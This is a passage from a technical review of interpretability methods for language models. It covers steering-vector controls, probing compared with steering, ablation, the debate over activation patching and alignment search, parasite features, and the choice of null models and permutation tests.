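*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested this with seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers, and Raj measured the probability the model gave to the answer that matched the behaviour. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, fixed them, and tested the vectors on new questions. This resulted in 109 settings, and Raj ran three kinds of control for each.

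| Control | What it has in common with the steering vector |
|---|---|
| Random direction | Length |
| Shuffled labels | Text pairs and procedure, but with a coin flip deciding which text in each pair counts as positive |
| Random direction with matched disruption | Average change in next-token probabilities on prompts about other behaviours |

The steering vectors moved the probability in the intended direction by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The average for each kind of control was near zero. Raj concludes that the effect is specific to the learned directions, but cautions that this doesn't mean a direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

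The result is evidence that steering does more than disturb the model, but averages can make the controls look weaker than they are. Half of random or shuffled directions should push behaviour the wrong way, so their effects could be strong and still average zero. Raj also steered each behaviour both up and down, so a disturbance that always raised the score would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, and would largely cancel out. Comparing the steering vector with the strongest controls is therefore important as well. Raj did this, but treats the result as descriptive because each setting had only 20 controls of each kind.

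Shuffled directions can be especially strong. Suppose each pair's difference has length 1, with 0.6 along a shared direction and 0.8 along a perpendicular direction of its own. With 100 pairs and random signs, the shared parts typically add up to a length of 0.6 × √100 = 6, and the perpendicular parts to 8. The total has length 10, so its cosine with the shared direction is typically about 0.6 or −0.6. Using more pairs doesn't reduce this overlap, because both parts grow at the same rate.

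This happened in Qwen3-14B, where a quarter of Luo and colleagues' shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. The real vector therefore missed the strict significance threshold for this control, although it had a larger effect than every random direction. A larger effect from a very similar direction isn't evidence that the real vector is irrelevant, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines alongside the result.

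Steering in both directions can also reveal that a vector is disrupting the model. Raj found that in free-form answers, the sycophancy score rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The hallucination vector had worked on two-choice questions, but in free text it seems mainly to have disrupted the model.

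### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can raise the average score while lowering the score on many inputs. If it raises the score by 3 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average still rises by 1. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Tan and colleagues in which CAA vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.

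A single linear readout can't produce this pattern, because adding the same vector would shift the readout by the same amount on every input. The failures therefore show that the model's response depends on the rest of the activation.

Azizi and colleagues attribute many of the failures to directions in which a tiny change to the steering vector has large and erratic effects. The vector's component along these directions made up only 1–5% of its squared length, but steering with that component alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. The bottom of that range is hardly worse than the 50% expected from a random direction. Removing the component provides better evidence, because it improved free-form text in all 25 cases they tested, even though the vector kept a cosine of at least 0.97 with the original.

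Some measurements made before steering can predict how reliable it will be. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested CAA on 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and also when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering vector. These results suggest that steering works best where one direction approximates the model's representation of a behaviour well.

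*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success across 50 behaviours. This may not conflict with Braun's results, because a larger difference doesn't always mean better separation. Two groups whose means differ by 4 overlap far more if each has a standard deviation of 8 than two groups whose means differ by 2 and that each have a standard deviation of 0.5.

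Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well, which is further evidence that successful steering doesn't identify one direction.

### More than 800 ways to write code

In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, Jacob G-W started with a vector of length 7 that made a small Qwen chat model reply in code when added at layer 8. Jacob G-W then used an optimiser to search for another vector, perpendicular to the first, that produced similar activations at layer 16, and repeated the search, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Most of the first 800 or so vectors made the model write code, although the space has only 2,048 dimensions.

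The 800 perpendicular steering vectors don't show that the model has 800 features for code. The squared cosines between one readout direction and any set of perpendicular vectors can add up to at most 1, so at most 11 of the vectors could have a cosine of 0.3 with the readout (11 × 0.09 = 0.99). But all 800 could have a cosine of about 0.035. At a length of 20, each would shift the readout by 20 × 0.035 = 0.7, as much as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. The new vectors did need a length of about 20, and the ones that Jacob G-W shortened to 7 stopped working.

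A single linear readout still can't account for everything. If each vector shifts the readout by 0.7, their average should also shift it by 0.7. Yet the average of the first 20 vectors made the model refuse the request instead of writing code. Averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length 20/√20 ≈ 4.5, and when Jacob G-W scaled such averages back up, the model wrote code again. So the vector's total length must matter, not only its component along one readout.

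The search was also designed to find vectors that the later layers turn into similar activations. Its success shows that many different changes at layer 8 can produce similar activations in later layers. One could find out whether the model uses any of these directions by checking whether they are active when it writes code without steering, as Jacob G-W suggested.

### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

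A probe is used to read a feature and a steering vector to change it, so their directions can differ. In the sheared activations (S + N, N) that raised the erasure count, let S now be a text's sentiment and N its formality. The best probe for sentiment has weights (1, −1), while the difference in means points along (1, 0).

Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises sentiment by 1 and does not change formality. Adding (0.5, −0.5), which points along the probe's weights, also raises sentiment by 1 but lowers formality by 0.5.

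Mennen's covariance formula relates the two directions, which are the same if the activations vary equally in all directions. A difference between them therefore comes from the statistics of the activations, but which one steers better depends on the model.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three models with directions proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for correlations, as a good probe does, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. They compared the directions at steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

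For truth and sentiment in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truth, steering with the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference in means. The in-between direction's advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

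Another reason is that probes can rely on directions that the model barely responds to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effects on later layers. The median steering score rose by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with Mistral and Qwen in between. Median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

The difference in means sometimes works less well for steering than a direction taken from probes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The difference in means separated the cases best, but steering with it reached a score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, raised the score from 0.132 to 0.530.

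### What ablation adds

Steering shows what happens when a researcher adds a direction to the model's activations, often at a strength the model would never produce itself. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for a behaviour, by removing it and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Steering and ablation can give different results. In a small Qwen model, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) added a vector for Chinese at layer 18 while the model was writing English. The share of Chinese in the output reached 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector of equal length. But when the model was already writing Chinese, ablating the direction in early or middle layers left the share at its usual 0.890. Ablating it at the last layer, layer 24, cut the share to 0.176. Chinese output therefore depends on the direction at the last layer, which steering alone couldn't show.

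The lack of an effect in earlier layers doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the direction there. The model may carry the same information along other directions, or later layers may restore what the ablation removed. A positive result also needs a control, because ablation can cause general damage, as it seems to have done in Pythia 12B. Removing one random direction is usually too weak a control, since in 4,096 dimensions it removes on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. A better control matches the amount of disruption, as with steering. Researchers can also replace a component with its value from another input, but this method has problems too.

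Ablation is better than steering at exposing a poor match between a direction and a readout. If the two have a cosine of 0.3, the readout's effective weight vector keeps √(1 − 0.09) ≈ 95% of its length after the direction is removed. The same direction would steer the model well, so a researcher who used only steering could easily mistake it for the direction the readout uses.

This advantage is smaller for the difference in means, because ablating it gives every linear readout the same average on both classes. In the earlier example with coordinates for truth and popularity, the difference in means is (2, 1). Ablating it changes a readout of popularity to 0.8 × popularity − 0.4 × truth, which averages zero on both true and false claims. A model that used only popularity would therefore also stop favouring true claims on average.

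To distinguish the two explanations, the researcher can compare how the model treats popular and unpopular false claims after the ablation. A model that reads popularity would still favour the popular ones, because popularity keeps a weight of 0.8. A model that reads truth would favour the unpopular ones, because its readout becomes 0.2 × truth − 0.4 × popularity.

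## Can causal tests credit a model with a mechanism it lacks?

Steering often pushes activations to values that the model never produces on its own. Activation patching can have the same problem, even though it copies a value from one of the model's own runs into another. When a training procedure chooses which part of the activation to copy, the patch can produce a combination of values that never occurs normally. The model may then behave as if it had a mechanism that it doesn't use.

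### From patching to alignment search

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with an example about famous landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the saved one. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks.

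A component can carry many kinds of information, so researchers often want to patch only a direction or subspace. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, learns which one to patch. It starts from a guess about the model's algorithm. For example, a model might add two-digit numbers by first working out whether the ones digits produce a carry. The base input 27 + 64 produces a carry, but the source input 18 + 11 doesn't. If we replace the base's carry value with the source's, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91.

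DAS makes the corresponding swap in the network. It rotates the base and source activations into new coordinates, replaces one or more of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network's output match the algorithm's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the two outputs match. If it is high, researchers may conclude that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that corresponding interventions have the same effect on both.

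### How a patch can create the effect it finds

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for one kind of sentence and −1 for another, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is 0 for both kinds, though a positive value would make the model give the answer that suits the first kind, and a negative value would make it give the answer that suits the second. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the model must get its answers from some other component.

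We now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have components 1/√2 and −1/√2 along it, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), and the model switches to the answer for the first kind of sentence. Patching the other way gives (0, −1), which also switches the answer as intended. If we look only at the outputs, the diagonal appears to store the kind of sentence.

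Yet patching the first number alone doesn't change the answer. Neither does patching the second alone, which replaces 0 with 0, or patching the whole activation. Patching along the diagonal changes the answer because it turns a difference in the first number into a value of the second that never normally occurs. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant", and they prove that an equal mix of the two has the largest effect.

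### A bystander in GPT-2

They found such a direction in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Previous research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block that processes each position separately, seemed to contribute very little.

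DAS still found a direction in that MLP that appeared to carry the signal. The table compares it with a direction from the residual stream after layer 8, through which the signal must pass. The preference is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one, so a 100% reduction would make the two scores equal on average.

| What the patch replaces | MLP, preference reduced by | MLP, answers flipped | Residual stream, preference reduced by | Residual stream, answers flipped |
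|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 124% | 55% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 4.2% | 141% | 75% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. (No direction there is strictly disconnected, so the team removed the part that three important later heads don't read from.) In the MLP, only the learned direction had a large effect, as in the two-number example.

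Makelov and colleagues then trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. The added change reduced the preference even more than the direction from the trained MLP did. The effect therefore requires activations that differ between the two kinds of sentence and an MLP whose output can reach the later heads, but nothing that the MLP has learned.

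### Is it really an illusion?

Several of the researchers behind DAS disagreed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that a legitimate direction can also have a disconnected part. This is plausible, because at least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output, so even a random direction would have about three-quarters of its squared length in those dimensions.

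Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third number's direction, the patched output was only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

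However, the 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues define a patch by a direction of length one. With that length the output is 5, so the correct direction passes, but so does the mix of the first two numbers. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), which is what remains of either candidate, so the test can't distinguish them in this network.

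Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating its hidden coordinates makes the supposedly illusory direction play the role of the third number. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, so their argument assumes that these components are meaningful units. They can't rule out that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP where such a direction exists.

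Wu and colleagues also object that a direction that flips only 4% of answers is the result of a failed search rather than a misleading success. They note that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the preference without changing any answer. But GPT-2's odds for the correct name start at about 33 to 1, and a 47% reduction in the log odds lowers them to roughly 6 to 1. Several components usually share a signal like this one, so patching one of them can matter without flipping the answer.

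The evidence from factual recall is weaker. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may not work for any other fact, and that the algorithm being tested is just "return the source's answer".

The two teams largely agree on the practical lesson for GPT-2. Wu and colleagues' DAS runs reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Requiring high accuracy on new examples and searching in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend, might therefore avoid the problem.

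### With a flexible enough map, any network can pass

DAS uses a rotation, which assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any invertible map between the activations and the new coordinates. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

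- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that an input can be recovered from its activation, and the third means that an activation leading to the required answer always exists. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore make every swap produce an activation with the right output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or whether it would work on new inputs.

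They tested this by using a reversible neural network as a nonlinear map. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and decides whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, accuracy for two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, and a researcher might have concluded that the network no longer kept the relevant variables there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights, where guessing would score 50%.

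The results were more extreme for the task with two names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to do the task only at around step 3,000. Linear maps were nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. The nonlinear map had probably learned much of the task itself, much as probes with a hidden layer can memorise random tags.

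In practice, not every algorithm was as easy to match. One that begins by copying the first of the four vectors stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their maps' limited capacity, since the vector does seem to be encoded in the activations.

### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions would exclude the result on random Pythia models, but the test could still credit a model with a mechanism it lacks. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) considers a rule that no competent English model should follow, which is to write "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A model can represent the subject's gender, which it needs for pronouns, and can have a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, so a linear map can join the two.

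They call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which changes the output. The two directions operate independently in the model, but the map uses differences along the first to move activations along the second.

Suppose an activation's first number is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The second number controls the verb, which is "are" if the number is above 0 and "is" otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −2) and (1, −2).

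A rotation has to read and change activations along the same direction. Patching along the diagonal changes the second number the most, but patching "the woman" into "the man" this way only turns (−1, −2) into (0, −1), so the model still writes "is". A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. For example, it could read only the first number and add (1, 2) for each unit of difference. The same patch then adds (2, 4) and gives (1, 2), so the model writes "are". Patching the other way gives (−1, −6), and the model writes "is".

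Rotations can also find parasites if the groups are far enough apart. If the first number were −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", patching along the diagonal would turn (−3, −2) into (0, 1), which is enough to produce "are".

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever there are two such directions, not parallel to each other, and

g/s > (m + t)/(2d).

Here g is the smallest distance between any activation and the thresholds at which the output changes, and s is the largest spread within a group along the discriminative direction. On the right, m is the largest value along the steering direction, t is the steering threshold, and d is the minimum distance of each group from the midpoint between them. Their construction requires this condition because a map that amplifies the difference between groups also amplifies differences within each group, which must not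 change the output. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

Unlike the illusion in GPT-2's MLP, these parasites can occur when neither direction is disconnected or dormant. The model may use both directions, but not together. Wu and colleagues' defence of directions with a disconnected part therefore doesn't settle whether a parasite is legitimate.

### Parasites in agreement and addition

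The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotated the activation, applied a linear function to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of them. In Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences more strongly than rotations did. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps, so restricting the search to rotations isn't a complete remedy.

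Addition is the more worrying case because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but attempts to find the carry with rotations failed in an earlier benchmark. The more flexible maps succeeded at layer 20, and a researcher could easily have reported finding the carry there.

Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, the intervention worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 3. Since the test succeeds for these false hypotheses too, its success for 10 is very weak evidence that Llama uses the carry to add 10.

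They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. The drop is larger than the ±0.13 points reported for the random subspaces, so the subspace may contribute a little, but Llama doesn't depend on it. Sutter and colleagues caution that later layers might compensate for the loss and that Llama could still represent the carry nonlinearly.

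A further check was to move activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and record how the output changed. For both parasites, the original inputs differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The inputs all lay in a region where the output stayed the same. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as one would expect if the model normally uses the feature to choose the verb.

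The team ran all these searches in the residual stream and tested the maps on new examples, so neither precaution is enough. A more direct check is to use the same kind of map to search for a variable that the model shouldn't have. This measures how easily the test succeeds when the hypothesis is false.

### Several circuits for one network

Even without a parasite, a causal test may accept several explanations of the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (subsets of a network's parts) could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass a causal alignment test on the same network, and one algorithm could align with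 different subspaces. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such incompatible explanations were also found for random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies for two sources of this ambiguity. If the data don't constrain the explanation enough, researchers can restrict which explanations they accept, for instance by limiting the map's capacity or preferring the smallest circuit. If the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, researchers need more targeted interventions.

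Suppose a network has two identical subnetworks, each of which detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and the output is on if either subnetwork is. Each subnetwork alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so there are at least two valid circuits. They are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help choose between them. Each subnetwork is also a backup for the other, so switching off just one doesn't change the output, which might suggest that the network doesn't use it. Switching off both at once turns the output off and reveals the backup.

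## Which null model answers which question?

Researchers have compared probes, SAEs and steering vectors against random networks, shuffled labels and random directions. These null models remove different things, so a result can exceed one null and only match another. Researchers therefore have to choose a null that fits their claim.

### The test, step by step

The procedure is the same for every null. Méloux and colleagues set it out as follows:

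1. Choose a statistic, a number that measures how strong the finding is, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Build many null models, for example 99 copies of the network with fresh random weights.
3. Run the identical analysis on each one.
4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the real model.

If b of the B null models score at least as high, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

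With 99 nulls, a result that beats them all has p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four nulls match or beat it, p = 5/100 = 0.05.

The added 1 counts the real model itself. If the real model is no different from the nulls, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it comes first one time in 100. Dividing b by B would give p = 0 in that case. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this is dangerous when there are many tests. Suppose 30,000 genes are each tested against 1,000 shuffles, and none of the genes has any effect. About 30 of them will score higher than all their shuffles, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any multiple-comparison correction. An SAE with 32,768 latents, tested the same way, would produce about 33 such false discoveries.

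With the correct formula, a latent would have to beat about 655,000 shuffles to pass a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents. Treating the search for the best latent as part of the analysis takes fewer shuffles. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shuffled the labels on two groups 200 times, and each time recorded the largest difference between the groups in any latent's average activation. These maxima averaged 1.43, while the largest difference with the real labels was 31.55. No shuffle reached 31.55, so p = 1/201. This is a single test, so it needs no correction. Similarly, a researcher who reports the best of 12 layers should compare it with the best of 12 layers in each null model.

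Méloux and colleagues used 100 random networks in this way in their probing tests on BERT. Their conclusion about sentiment changed for every layer when they used these networks as the null instead of guessing.

With 100 nulls, p can't fall below 1/101, however large the gap between the trained model and the nulls is. In Pythia-160m, probes for the location of places did about 25 standard deviations better on the final trained layers than on random ones. A gap of five standard deviations would probably have given the same p-value, so researchers should report the gap too.

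### What each null removes

Beating a null refutes one sceptical explanation of a finding and leaves others open.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Explanation it can refute | Explanation it can't refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations and class sizes | Link between activations and labels | Any labels would have worked | The probe reads the label from the input words |
| Random rotation of activations | Distances and angles between activations | The model's own coordinates | Single neurons match the concept no better than random directions do | A probe would do as well on an untrained network |
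| Random weights, embeddings included | Architecture and input text | Everything the model learned | Training made no difference | The trained embeddings do all the work |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Architecture, text and embeddings | What the layers learned | The embeddings do all the work | The layers encode the concept, but the model never uses it |
| One block re-randomised | All the other blocks | What that block learned | The block's training made no difference | The change comes from giving later blocks unfamiliar inputs |
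| Early checkpoint | Architecture and the first part of training | What the model learned later | The finding predates the ability it should explain | It arose with the ability but doesn't contribute to it |

A random rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons. If one neuron out of 768 carries the whole difference between two classes, a rotation spreads that difference over all 768, and each typically gets about 1/√768 ≈ 4% of it. A rotation is useless for testing a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score.

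This rotation null would help interpret the units in V-JEPA 2 that each prefer one heading. Any weighted sum of a heading's sine and cosine peaks at a single heading, so rotated activations would also contain units with preferred headings all around the circle. It would therefore be more informative to test whether the model's own units are more sharply tuned than the rotated ones.

The details of a shuffle also matter. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted people's lists of the properties of everyday concepts from BERT's word embeddings. On one set of lists, the score was 0.25 for the real properties, 0.10 for shuffled lists that were as sparse as the real ones, and 0.01 for random noise. The real score is 25 times the noise score but only 2.5 times the shuffled score. The embeddings still seem to contain some information about the properties, because 0.10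 is well below 0.25, although the paper describes the shuffled scores as nearly as high as the real ones.

They also tested a narrower claim by giving each concept a random category and leaving its other properties unchanged. The score fell only to 0.23. This suggests the original score is poor evidence that the embeddings encode categories, though we would also expect a small fall if categories make up a small share of the properties.

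Re-randomising one block can leave most of a network's behaviour intact. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, re-randomised a block of an image classifier whose skip connections carry activations past each block, much as a transformer's residual stream does. The classifier's scores for its 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. An accurate map of the pixels behind a decision should then also stay much the same, so similar maps before and after don't count against the method that produced them. A method that outputs pure noise would easily pass a test that requires the maps to change, because its maps would never resemble each other.

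The null can also be a random part of the same network. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) examined circuits that earlier research had proposed for four tasks. They disabled each circuit and compared the damage with that from disabling random circuits of the same size. When they drew the random circuits from the rest of the network, all four proposed circuits passed. When they drew from the whole network, the one for completing Python documentation failed. The second comparison is harder to pass because a random circuit may include parts of the proposed one.

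The same study also found that, for two tasks, replacing the proposed circuit's activations with those from similar prompts did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations. In such cases, damage is a poor measure of a circuit's importance, whichever null model is used.

### 141 hypotheses about gene models

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied a series of nulls to scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about the geometry of their activations. Many concerned whether a geometric measure helps identify pairs of genes in which one regulates the other. The usual statistic was the gain in AUC over a baseline, and a result had to exceed the 95th percentile of the null models' scores.

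Some of the nulls shuffled the activations or the labels of the gene pairs. A stricter null swapped labels only between pairs whose genes were active together to a similar degree. Genes that are active together tend to have similar activations even if neither regulates the other, and this null preserves that tendency. With this null, the gain from one distance measure fell from 0.017 to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of three tissue datasets.

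At least 15 hypotheses had raw gains above 0.03 that vanished under strict nulls. A curvature measure raised AUC by 0.079 on average and helped in all 24 tests, but failed against the nulls in all six combinations of tissue and data split. Another measure had a gain of 0.112 and passed in only one of the six. A large, consistent gain can still be an artifact if the null models gain about as much.

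Adding information can increase a method's gain while making that gain harder to distinguish from the nulls. The best-supported finding came from combining clusters in scGPT's activations with a database of which genes activate or repress others. This raised AUC by 0.094 and passed in every group. As the AI system added more biological databases, the gain grew to 0.134, but the share of groups that passed fell to zero. Kendiukhov attributes this to the added information being correlated with structure that the nulls preserved, which let the nulls reproduce more of the gain.

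About 27 hypotheses passed their main null, but fewer than 15 passed the strictest test, which used the highest threshold from any of the nulls. At a 5% threshold, about seven of 141 false hypotheses would pass a single test by chance. To guard against such chance passes, Kendiukhov called a finding robust only if it held in all three tissue datasets and both kinds of data split.

A null result can also be hard to interpret. In nearly every layer, scGPT's activations had more loops than shuffled activations did. But they had no more loops than a null model that rewired the links between neighbouring genes while keeping each gene's number of links. This suggests that the number of links is enough to produce the loops, since the rewiring scrambles which genes are neighbours. Kendiukhov instead concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours.

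None of these nulls re-randomised the models' weights. Doing so would help check the finding that Kendiukhov considers the strongest evidence of real biology, a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' gene geometries after alignment. Both models processed cells from the same tissues, so two untrained networks might also agree to some extent.

### Knockoffs for latents

Researchers can also build a null for each latent. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to find latents related to sentiment. A knockoff is an artificial variable, generated without using the labels, that correlates with the other latents just as the original latent does.

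Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He used a single classifier to predict sentiment from the latents and their 512 knockoffs together. Each latent's score, W, is the size of its classifier weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

If a latent adds nothing about sentiment beyond what the other latents contain, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless latents have W at or above t. The method selects all latents with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

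(1 + number with W ≤ −t)/(number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The permitted false discovery rate, q, is the maximum expected share of useless latents among those selected. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower, because 11 gives (1 + 11)/129 ≈ 0.093, while 12 would give 0.101, which exceeds q. The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 latents could be useless.

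Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) explains that knockoffs test whether a variable adds information beyond all the others. If two latents are identical, neither adds anything to the other, so both count as useless even if each predicts sentiment perfectly. Feature splitting and absorption make overlap between latents likely.

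The guarantee is also only approximate, because Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution. One of the top three latents fired on only 5% of sentences and was zero on the rest. A normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero, so the latent and its copy aren't interchangeable.

Passing shows that a latent is associated with sentiment, and a latent for the word "awful" in a random network could pass too. Passing also doesn't show what happens if someone changes the latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the top latent in a statistical ranking barely changed this rate, while removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example as an illustration, but across four pairs of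 models and SAEs, latents chosen by their estimated effect on the output also had larger effects on new prompts than latents chosen by correlation.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample or the random seed, or the analyst omitted a correction, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. An example is a linear probe for a label that depends on distance from zero.
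- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher reports that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and a suitable null exposes many mismatches. Misspecification shows up as a poor fit. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest problem, and null models don't solve it.

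Their example is a simpler version of the network with two identical subnetworks. Units A and B both copy the input, 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so a circuit with only A or only B reproduces the output. Suppose we compare each circuit with 99 random networks, none of which does the task perfectly. Both circuits get p = 0.01, because the test compares each one with the random networks and not with the other circuit. Using more random networks or more inputs wouldn't distinguish the two circuits.

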